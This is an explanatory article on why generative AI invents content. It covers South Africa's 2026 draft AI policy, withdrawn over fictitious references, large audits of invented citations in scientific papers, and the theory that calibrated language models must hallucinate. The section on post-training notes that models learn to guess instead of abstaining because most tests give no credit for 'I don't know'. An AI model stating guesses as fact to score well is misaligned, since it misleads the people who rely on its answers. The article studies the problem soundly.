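# Why generative AI invents content, and where to stop it before publication

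## What hallucinated content is and how it reaches publication

Generative AI systems produce text, images or computer code in answer to a request. Those that write text are built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict what comes next. Most of what these systems write is fluent and much of it is correct, but some of it is false and written in the same assured tone. This false content is usually called hallucination. A common form is the invented reference, a citation to an article, court case or web page that does not exist. Invented references have appeared in scientific papers, court filings and, in April 2026, a government's plan for regulating AI.

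### A national policy with invented sources

On 10 April 2026, South Africa's government gazette published the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) for public comment until 10 June. Cabinet had approved the draft on 25 March. The department described the draft's preparation as "phased, consultative, and evidence-based". The document was 86 pages long and ended with a list of 67 references.

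Two weeks later, News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) reported that at least six of the sources on the list did not exist, and it named five. One was an article in an "AI Policy Journal", a publication News24 could not trace. The other four named real journals, but nobody could find evidence that those journals had published the articles. The draft credited a 2022 article in the *South African Journal of Philosophy* to "Burman, A., & Sewpersadh, K.", with volume, issue and page numbers, but the journal's managing editor told News24 that nobody called Burman had ever written for it. The department first replied that it was looking into "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the substance of the policy.

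That position lasted a few days at most. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced that he was withdrawing the draft. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes him as calling the failure "not a mere technical issue". In a statement quoted in CNA's *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, he said the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' formal notice, *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), came out on 12 June, two days after the comment period was due to end.

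How the fake references got into the draft policy is only partly known, and most of what is known emerged at a parliamentary hearing on 26 May. According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, officials had used a Chilean document as background material and translated it from Spanish. Two officials later acknowledged that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had been used in editing the draft, which nobody had disclosed at the time. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said the references came from the Chilean document. But when the committee's chairperson asked whether the fictitious references in the South African policy had come from it, she would not confirm that they had.

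Simple copying looks unlikely. Of the five invented titles that News24 printed, four mention South Africa and the fifth mentions Africa, which would be unusual for references in a Chilean text. It seems more likely that ChatGPT produced them while someone was translating or editing, but this is an inference from the titles. Moonstone's account doesn't include the wording of any request to ChatGPT or indicate whether the program was searching the web at the time. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reported that the department's investigation was still open in mid-June.

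More is known about the review than about the drafting. The text went through several rounds of review inside the department, then to the minister, then to Cabinet. Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully) — new draft AI policy will be ready by March*, quotes Malatsi as saying that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft on. That feedback did not cover the references, and the department learned of the problem from the press. iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026) takes its title from Malatsi's explanation that he had assumed officials doing their work honestly would declare any reliance on AI. In ITWeb's *MPs question minister’s handling of revised AI policy*, he tells Parliament that the department had no internal system for detecting undeclared AI use or authenticating what AI had written.

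TechCentral's *Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle* (2026) reports a similar case from the same week, in which South Africa's home affairs department suspended two officials over hallucinated references in an immigration white paper that Cabinet had also approved. The communications department suspended two of its own officials as a precaution, and Malatsi appointed seven outside experts to review the AI policy and its evidence. According to iAfrica, the World Bank left South Africa off its 2026 map of economies with a national AI strategy, citing the policy's withdrawal. A new draft was due before Cabinet in November 2026, but by September the minister was aiming for March 2027. In late November, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the officials redrafting the policy had told Parliament's communications committee they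 had no mandate to brief it.

### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. This definition is incomplete for a model that works from documents, because a summary can misreport a document and still happen to be true. A hallucination is therefore a plausible statement that a model presents as true but that is false or unsupported by its source. Plausibility matters because gibberish is unlikely to deceive readers. In the similarly titled technical paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different title, along with a year and a well-known university, and none got the title or the year right.

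Some researchers instead define a hallucination as output that is not grounded in the training data or the user's prompt, a definition Kalai and colleagues also mention. The Burman article gets the same classification under both definitions, but a repeated human error does not. If a widely copied web page gives the wrong year for a treaty and a model trained on it repeats that year, the answer is a hallucination by the first definition because it is false, but not by the second, because it is grounded in the training data. A person made the mistake first, and the remedy is to correct the page or drop it from the training data. If the invented references did come from Chile and an official merely carried them over, the official was also repeating an existing error, whether a person or a machine had made it.

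The South African list also has an entry for "Goodfellow, I., Yoshua, B., & Aaron, C.", which turns the first names of Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville into surnames. The book exists, and the link leads to it. People make this kind of mistake and copy it from one bibliography to the next, so the entry alone doesn't show whether a person or a program was responsible.

A misattribution cites a real work for a claim it does not contain. The list includes a well-known 2015 review of deep learning in *Nature*. If the draft had cited that review for a figure on South African unemployment, that would have been a misattribution. Both models and careless authors make this error. Misattributions differ from invented references mainly in being harder to detect. Anyone who searches for the title will catch an invented article, but a misattributed one appears in the search results, so someone has to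 read it to find the error.

A deliberate lie requires a person who knows better and means to mislead, such as a job applicant who adds a made-up article to a list of publications. That entry could look just like one ChatGPT made up. Calling a model's output a hallucination does not show whether the model or the user intended to mislead. The department itself complained about the failure to disclose and to check.

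### From training to the printed page

A chatbot is built in several stages, and falsehoods can enter at each one. The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer trains a model on an enormous corpus of text, adjusting it repeatedly until it predicts the next word well. The result is called a base model. The corpus contains errors and half-truths, which the model can learn. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that fits the distribution of its training text well should still generate certain kinds of error, even if every sentence in that text were true.

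The reason is that some facts follow a pattern and others do not. Spelling follows a pattern, so models rarely misspell words, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from anything else about them. A reference contains both kinds of fact. Its form (surname, year, title, journal, volume, pages) is as regular as spelling, and a model learns it thoroughly. Which surname goes with which title is closer to a birthday. A model that has learned the form but not which details belong together can fill in every part with something plausible, and the Burman entry looks like the result.

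Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it worked examples of good answers, train it on people's preferences between answers, and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that these methods reduce hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The methods can also teach a model to abstain, by declining to answer or saying "I don't know". But most tests give no credit for abstaining, so a model built to score well on them learns to guess.

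Many products then connect the model to a search engine or database. In this process, called retrieval grounding, the software sends a query and gives the model the pages it finds, and the model answers from them. Readers can check a reference against the page it links to, but retrieval can fail in new ways. The search may not run, or may return a page that is outdated or wrong. The model may also misreport a good page, or fill a gap in it from what it learned in training, so that the reader sees a false sentence beside a genuine link.

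Finally, a company puts the model into a product and chooses the default settings, such as whether search is on, how long answers are, and how sources appear. A user who asks for ten references with search off may get ten neatly formatted ones, some real and some invented. Once the user pastes them into a draft, nothing shows that they came from a chatbot unless somebody writes it down. From then on, the only safeguard is people checking the references, and in Pretoria each reader seems to have relied on the previous one to do it.

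### Calibration

It would help if a model could at least estimate fairly well how likely its answers are to be right. This is called calibration. A weather forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days she says this. The 30 dry days don't count against her. Similarly, a model is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to its answers match the share that are right.

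A calibrated model can still state falsehoods. If a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions with 70% confidence in each answer, about 30 of the answers will be wrong. Showing the 70% with each answer warns the reader. If the product omits it and states every answer as fact, the reader cannot tell from the wording which answers are wrong.

Calibration does not even require knowledge. A forecaster who looks up how often it rains in her city and announces that figure every morning will be calibrated and of no use to anyone planning a picnic. Kalai and colleagues make the same point formally. Write *p* for the distribution of the training text, *p̂* for the model's, *X* for the set of all plausible texts and *E* for those among them that are errors. Their measure of miscalibration is

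δ = |*p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*)|,

where *A* is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. Now take a model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly, 1/|*X*| to each text. Since the errors are only some of the texts, 1/|*X*| is smaller than 1/|*E*|, so no text makes it into *A*, both terms are zero and δ is zero. By this measure the calibration is perfect, and the model's error rate is |*E*|/|*X*|. If the plausible texts are the 365 possible birthdays of one person, it is wrong 364 times in 365.

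Calibration does help decide when a model should not answer. If a calibrated model answers only when it assigns its answer a probability of 90% or more, at most about one answer in ten will be wrong. It will leave the other questions unanswered, which makes it harder to measure how often a model hallucinates.

### Why hallucination rates do not compare

Suppose a model gets 57 of 100 questions right and 37 wrong, and abstains on 6. Its 37 errors are 37% of all the questions, 39% of the 94 it attempted, and 86% of the 43 it did not answer correctly. A study can report any of these three percentages as "the hallucination rate".

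The table compares this made-up model with two real ones. OpenAI published the real models' results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three columns are calculated from the first three.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted answers | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up example | 57 | 37 | 6 | 37% | 39% | 86% |
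| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 75% | 76% | 99% |

If all three models had taken the same test, gpt-5-thinking-mini would be the most reliable by the first rate and the made-up model by the second. Both rates are valid. Dividing errors by all questions shows how often asking a question will produce a falsehood, while dividing them by attempts shows how far to trust an answer the model gives. The third rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so it can badly mislead anyone who takes it for an overall error rate. For example, a model with 99 right answers, 1 wrong answer and no abstentions scores 100%.

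Studies differ in other ways that calculation can't correct. Some use hard questions and some easy ones, some let the model search, and some count a copied error where others, using the grounding definition, would not. They also count different things. In the South African draft, the rate is 6 of 67 references, or 9%. But 28 of the 67 are submissions to the government from companies, public bodies and individuals, which nobody would expect a chatbot to invent. Without those, the rate is 6 of 39, or 15%, provided that the sixth reference, which News24 did not print, is among the 39. If the unit is documents, the rate is one out of one. The count of six is itself uncertain, because News24 gave it as a minimum, while Malatsi, in iAfrica's *Malatsi Tells Parliament Department Only Caught AI-Hallucinated Citations After Media Exposé*, speaks of "up to a maximum of six".

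## Invented references in published scientific papers

The largest counts of invented references come from science. Papers list their sources in a fairly standard form, and databases hold the titles of most published research, so software can look up millions of references and flag the ones it cannot find. Two groups published such audits in May 2026, each covering about 2.5 million papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025 alone. A letter to *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four co-authors counted 4,046 in papers from just over three years. Both groups found a steep rise. Their totals probably differ mostly because they could check different references.

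### Counting the excess

Zhao and colleagues collected 111 million references from three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, and one archive of journal articles. The servers were arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The archive was PubMed Central, which holds biomedical papers. They sampled a random tenth of its papers from 2020 to 2025.

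Their software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references. A small language model then removed entries that were not academic works, and a second attempt at reading the titles brought the unmatched share down to 1.54%. The last step was a Google Scholar search for the remaining references. The check compared only titles, so a reference with a real title but the wrong year or journal would pass.

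Even after all this, an unmatched reference may be perfectly real. It may cite an obscure report, or the software may have garbled the title while reading a PDF. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, shows how badly raw counts can mislead. İlter checked 5,514 references in 50 surveys of AI research and classed 939 of them, or 17%, as "phantoms". But 737 of the 939 were real papers whose details had come out of the PDF corrupted. Only 48, under 1% of all the references, resembled nothing in the databases. İlter has since retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

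Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate only the overall rate of invented references. They measured how often matching failed before language models came into wide use, and found that the rate stayed fairly stable through late 2022. They treat that as the normal failure rate and count only the excess above it. If 1% of references went unmatched in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025, for example, they would estimate that 0.4% of all references in 2025 were invented, but they couldn't identify which ones.

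| Collection | References examined | Excess unmatched, August 2025 | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million (10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data stop in August 2025, when the four monthly estimates add up to 12,738. Zhao and colleagues got their figure of 146,932 for the year by assuming that the trends continued to December. Twelve months at the August level would give about 153,000, so their figure does not depend on a steep extrapolation. It is still a projection, and its last few digits mean little. Almost two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the estimate of 8,140 appears to be the sample's count multiplied by ten.

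The subtraction assumes that the normal failure rate did not change. It may have risen, because databases take time to list new work. A 2025 paper's reference to something from the previous month may fail to match for that reason alone, whereas databases have had years to list the work cited in a 2021 paper. The Google Scholar search should find many of these recent works, and Zhao and colleagues report that their sensitivity tests gave consistent results. They also used the wording of abstracts to estimate how heavily arXiv authors relied on language models for writing. Subfields with stronger signs of AI writing had a higher excess (a correlation of 0.441), and so did individual papers. This suggests that language models contributed to the excess, though fast-moving fields such as computer science may both use more AI and cite newer work.

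Manual checks show that invented references are becoming more common, at least in computing. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three conferences on language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. The researchers' software flagged 2,950 papers with at least one reference it could not find. They then searched for the flagged references themselves, stopping at the first confirmed invention in each paper. Nine in ten flagged papers were false alarms. The remaining 295 contained at least one invented reference; 20 were from 2024 and 275 from 2025, a rise from 0.28% to 2.59% of each year's papers. At EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences, the share was 3.7%.

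Two other hand-checked audits found smaller rises. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security venues and confirmed invalid references in 604. The share of affected papers rose from an average of 0.89% over 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) confirmed 3 invented references at the main American conference on teaching computer science in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

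### A few in each of many papers

The rise seems to come mostly from papers with a few invented references each, rather than from a handful of junk papers full of them. Zhao and colleagues sorted papers by the share of their references that went unmatched. On arXiv, the proportion of papers with a small unmatched share, up to 10%, rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the proportion with half or more unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The other three collections show the same pattern, although on SSRN the proportion with half or more unmatched also rose by 2 points. Similarly, Topaz's team found that 91% of their affected papers had just one or two invented references.

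That fits an author who pastes in a chatbot's suggestions without checking each one. Newcomers and people working alone or in small teams seem most likely to do this. On arXiv, last-named authors on papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than authors on comparable papers. They know less of the literature to check a suggestion against and have fewer colleagues to catch a mistake.

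The invented references are plausible enough to fool a specialist in a hurry. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an extreme case from the *Lancet* letter. In a 2025 paper on urinary diversion surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked did not exist. Each fake fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors. The rate of invented references was 57% higher in review articles, which doctors rely on for summaries of the evidence, than in other papers.

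### Why the *Lancet* count is so much smaller

Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central alone, in the single month of August 2025, is twice what Topaz's team found in three years. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that Topaz's team took 2,471,758 papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026, with 125.6 million references, and checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, the number that database assigns to each publication. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) gives a slightly broader condition, that a reference had either a PubMed identifier or a DOI, the permanent code that publishers give to articles.

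The software looked up each identifier and compared the record it found with the reference as printed. If several filters did not rule out a mismatch as a false alarm, the software searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A title that appeared in none of them counted as fabricated. If the title existed and only the identifier was wrong, the team recorded a reference error instead.

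An invented work has no identifier of its own, so it can enter this audit only if its reference carries one that belongs to something else. In an experiment by Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 invented references, and 21 of them led to real but unrelated articles. Invented references with no identifier are among the 28.5 million references that Topaz's team left out, where one would expect to find most inventions.

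In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz's team found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checkable references per paper, that is roughly 1 invented reference in 7,700. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central is some twenty times higher, at 0.27%, or about 1 in 370. By a rough calculation, the two rates would agree if a little over 1% of the unchecked references were invented, which is not implausible.

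The groups also accepted different kinds of error. Topaz's team estimated that 91% of the references they labelled fabricated really were, but did not estimate how many they missed. Zhao and colleagues' total includes invented references that nobody can individually identify, along with anything else that made matching harder after 2022. Their total is probably closer to the true scale, and Topaz's *Lancet* count is better read as a minimum. But only a list like Topaz's can help an editor correct a particular paper.

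There is no such disagreement about the trend. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the *Lancet* figures for papers with at least one invented reference: 1 in 2,828 in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025, and 1 in 277 in 2026 up to 18 February, a tenfold rise since 2023. The press usually quotes a twelvefold rise, which refers to the number of invented references per 10,000 papers.

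### What the counts cannot trace

None of these audits included the authors' chatbot conversations, so they cannot show which model or version produced an invented reference, whether it was searching the web, or how the author worded the request. Some of the invented references may not have come from a model at all. Topaz's team listed paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts) and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes, and found that one pair of authors was behind 11 papers in a single surgical journal containing 15 invented references in total.

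Topaz's team and Zhao and colleagues both found that the sharpest rise in invented references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, but they explain the delay differently. Topaz's team attributed it to publishing, since a paper takes 100 to 200 days to get from submission to print. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues found the same delay on preprint servers, where papers appear without waiting for a journal. They suggest instead that the rise came with AI search and research assistants that gather citations from the web. If they are right, adding search to chatbots did not solve the problem and may have made people more willing to accept the references. Neither group tested its explanation. In laboratory studies, where the model and the request are known, rates of invented references have ranged from under 20% to over 90%, so the rate clearly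 depends on the setting.

The audits also leave out misattributions, which pass every check described here and which Zhao and colleagues think are the more common error.

### Past moderators and reviewers

Volunteer moderators screen submissions to arXiv with help from software, but they do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues, who had access to 30,981 rejected manuscripts, estimated that by August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators seem to catch invented references by accident, when they reject a paper for other faults. Because accepted papers far outnumber rejected ones, 78.8% of the invented references still got past moderation.

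Journals did little better at removing invented references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to the versions that journals later published, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. The true figure may be somewhat lower if some of the unmatched references were real works missing from the databases, because editors would have had no reason to remove those. The rate of invented references was markedly lower in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and markedly higher in the least influential tenth, but among the rest it varied between 0.11% and 0.24% with no clear relation to influence.

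In Xu and colleagues' survey of researchers, which received 94 usable responses, 76.7% of those who review papers said they did not check references thoroughly. Among authors, 41.5% admitted pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them.

### Works that exist only in the databases

Searching for a reference's title, the obvious way to check it, is becoming less reliable. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them. If a published paper cites an invented article, that article can get its own entry, which the next person to search for it will find. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries, with no real publication behind them, have increased steeply since 2024 in references from all four collections.

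Sakai and colleagues describe a Google Scholar entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts: An effective jailbreaking method for llms", supposedly by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang in the proceedings of ACL 2024. At least two real papers cite it, but the proceedings contain no such paper, and Sakai's team could find nothing with a similar title anywhere.

In their audits, Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, and Topaz's team counted a reference as invented only if its title was absent from Google Scholar. An invented reference that enough people have copied would therefore pass both tests, and future audits that use the same rules will miss more such references. Models trained on papers that cite invented titles may also learn those titles.

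Sakai and colleagues see the contaminated databases as a reason not to punish authors straight away. Someone who copied the jailbreaking reference from Google Scholar was careless, but may not have used a chatbot.

### Bans, retractions and automatic checks

arXiv has taken a harder line. On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced on X that authors would face a one-year ban if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked what a language model wrote. His examples, which 404 Media quotes, include hallucinated references and chatbot remarks left in the text. After the ban, authors may post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted. Dietterich's argument was that with such evidence "we can't trust anything in the paper". ETV Bharat (2026) reports that one offence is enough, but that a moderator must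 flag it, a section chair must confirm it, and the author can appeal. CERN Courier describes the ban as stricter enforcement of existing policy rather than a new rule.

Dietterich's argument is strongest when half of a paper's references are invented. Most affected papers have one or two invented references among dozens of real ones, which is weaker evidence that their results are bad. Invented references are also hard to catch. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts supported the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

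Matthew Gault (2026) reported in October that submissions to arXiv had doubled in two years and that moderators were struggling to keep up. From 1 October arXiv limited each author to two papers a month, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), citing a report in *Nature*. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv still received 42,000 new papers that month. It is unknown whether the ban or the cap has reduced invented references, because Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025 and Topaz's in February 2026, before either measure began.

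Publishers have acted mainly on the worst cases. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes how Springer Nature retracted a machine-learning book in which it could not verify 25 of the 46 references, and an article in which 12 of the 14 reportedly did not exist. Publishers usually do not respond to the more typical paper, which has one or two invented references. When Topaz's team did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*.

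Topaz's team want publishers to check references automatically before peer review. In 2026, the ACL conference checked the final versions of papers it had already accepted and found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 of them, according to Badalova and Mayr. So a check can catch invented references that reviewers miss, at least when someone follows up on the results.

Software cannot yet identify invented references unaided. Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents, 33 of which they had found to be invented or otherwise faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 faulty ones. At RefChecker's rate, a paper with 40 genuine references would produce about 20 false alarms, though the test documents may have been harder than most. Somebody has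 to look up every flagged reference, and Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530.

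## Birthdays and other facts that appear once in the training data

The audits count invented references but cannot show why models produce them. One cause is pretraining, because a base model can be expected to make some errors even when all its training text is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gave the first version of the proof. OpenAI's 2025 preprint extended the argument to questions and to the answer "I don't know". A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

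The usual example is a birthday. "Why Language Models Hallucinate", a preprint, describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### A test that any language model can take

The proof divides the plausible texts, *X*, into errors, *E*, and valid texts, *V*. The division can follow any definition of an error, which avoids disputes over what counts as a hallucination. In the proof, the training text follows a distribution *p* that contains no errors.

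In what the researchers call the "Is-It-Valid" problem, a language model takes an exam in which it must mark each text valid or invalid. Half the texts come from the training distribution, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked at random, each with an equal chance. Any language model can take the exam because it gives every text a probability. It marks a text valid if that probability is above 1/|*E*| and invalid otherwise.

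Write *m* for the share of items this rule marks wrongly, and *g* for the share of errors in what the model generates. Then

*g* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the measure of miscalibration from the first section, which compares the model with the training text on everything above the threshold. When δ is small and there are many more errors than valid texts, a model generates errors at least about twice as often as it marks texts incorrectly.

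The factor of two comes from comparing the exam with the model's own writing, for each kind of wrong mark:

- An error that the rule marks valid makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the exam. The model generates that same error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as much.
- Valid texts that the rule marks invalid lie below the threshold. If they make up 10% of real text, they make up 5% of the exam. A calibrated model also gives about 10% of its probability to texts below the threshold. Valid texts can absorb very little of that, since there are only |*V*| of them and each gets at most 1/|*E*|. The rest must go to errors.

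For the model that guesses evenly among 365 possible birthdays, the inequality's lower bound is very close to the actual error rate. Each date's probability is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule marks every date invalid. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes *m* one half. With δ at zero, the inequality gives a minimum error rate of 363/364, or 99.725%, and the actual rate is 99.726%.

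Other weaknesses can make a model fail the exam. A trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from the previous two, cannot tell whether "completely out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind". If the two are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. In the preprint's trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as 2 or 3, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counted correctly. A better model solves these problems, but no model can work out a birthday missing from its data.

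### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over the training text. The loss is high when the model gives that text a low probability.

Take the set *A* of texts above the threshold, multiply their probabilities by a factor *k*, and rescale everything so that the total is still one. The loss changes by

−*p*(*A*) log *k* + log(1 + (*k* − 1) *p̂*(*A*)).

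At *k* = 1, the slope of this expression is *p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*), which has absolute value δ. If δ is not zero, training can lower the loss by slightly raising or lowering *k*. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. On a multiple-choice exam, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning. But Kalai and Vempala point out that calibration on multiple-choice answers differs from calibration over free text.

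### Estimating what the data leave out

The next step is to estimate how often a model will be asked about a fact that was not in its training data. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a collection holds ten birthday notices: four for Einstein, three for Marie Curie, and one each for Ann, Ben and Carl. If you set aside one notice at a time, the other nine include another for the same person in every case except Ann's, Ben's and Carl's. Those are three of the ten, so the chance that the next notice will be about somebody new is roughly 30%.

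This is the singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate. Its denominator is the number of notices (3 of 10), not the number of people (3 of 5). A model may memorise a date that appears only once, so it may still get Ann's birthday right. The singletons only help estimate how many people are missing from the data entirely, and the unavoidable errors concern those people.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* connects this estimate to the exam. For a person missing from the data, the true date has no connection with anything the model learned, so one can imagine somebody drawing it at random after training has finished. If the rule accepts many dates, it will probably accept the true one but also many wrong ones; if it accepts few, the reverse happens. Either way it can expect to get half of that person's share of the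 exam wrong. The factor of two in the inequality then turns this half into the whole missing share, which the singleton rate estimates. The result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

*g* ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *s* is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples, and |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the true answer and "I don't know". The term with *N* allows for chance in the sample.

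In the preprint's example, 20% of birthday facts are singletons. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or 0.55%. With δ at zero and a million examples, the sampling term is (35 + 82.9)/1,000, or 11.8%, so the model must invent at least 7.7% of its answers. With a hundred million examples, the sampling term falls to 1.5% and the minimum rises to 18%.

| Birthday examples | Sampling term | Minimum for any calibrated model | Maximum for a simple guessing model |
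|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |

The last column comes from the second half of the theorem, which describes a model that memorises every date it has seen and guesses evenly among all the dates for everyone else. This model is perfectly calibrated, and with a probability of at least 99% its error rate stays below *s* − *s*/(|*E*| + 1) + 13/√*N*. With a hundred million examples, the minimum and maximum are only two percentage points apart, so the minimum could be raised only slightly. The figure for a million examples is low because the proof is cautious, not because smaller datasets are safer. Below about 330,000 examples, the proof gives no minimum.

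The *Nature* version has the same constants as the preprint, so the figures hold for both. The supplement shows that the constants are rounded up, from 34.2 (6 ln 300) to 35 and from 12.5 to 13. The 2024 bound would not have worked for birthdays. It subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods, which for birthdays is 300/364, or 82%. With a singleton rate of 20%, the bound would be negative. It suits facts with far more false versions, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why.

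The 20% is an illustration, not a measurement of a real corpus. The bound assumes that users ask about each person's birthday in proportion to how often the training text mentions it. If users ask more often about obscure people, the error rate will be higher.

### How well the premises hold

The theorem assumes that facts follow no pattern. Birthdays nearly fit this assumption, but many other details are partly predictable. A model can use a surname to guess a nationality, or a journal's name to guess the subject of its articles. These clues make some unseen statements more likely than others, so a model can guess more accurately than the theorem allows.

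A model can also give a false answer when it has learned the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. Across 2,925 questions and eight setups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models without web search, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the question gave only the two names as choices. Models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts on their own. In these cases the model did not use facts it had learned, so the singleton rate does not explain the errors.

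The least troubling assumption is that the training data contains no errors. This is plainly false, but errors in real data should only raise the hallucination rate.

Calibration matters more, because δ is subtracted directly from the minimum. In the example with a hundred million birthdays, a δ of 0.05 lowers the minimum from 18% to 13%, and a δ of 0.18 lowers it to zero. The argument from the loss makes a small δ plausible for a base model. It does not apply to a chatbot after post-training, because developers also train the chatbot for other goals.

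The theorem also assumes that each fact can be stated in only one way, such as a date in a fixed format, although ordinary language allows many. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when a fact can be stated in several ways, but they do not prove it. Kalai and Vempala handle differences in wording by assigning probabilities to pieces of information rather than to strings of words. This distinction affects how a singleton rate is measured. A program that compares sentences would count "Ann was born on 4 May" and "Ann's birthday is 4 May" as two singletons, although they are one fact that appears twice.

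The estimate assumes that each training example is an independent draw. Text is often copied between web pages, and developers remove many of the copies, so a real corpus does not meet this condition exactly. Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts can appear only once even in a corpus that covers much of the web, because obscure records, such as the minutes of public meetings, often have no second source. In data that follow a power law, as word frequencies do, the share of items that appear exactly once often stays constant as the dataset grows.

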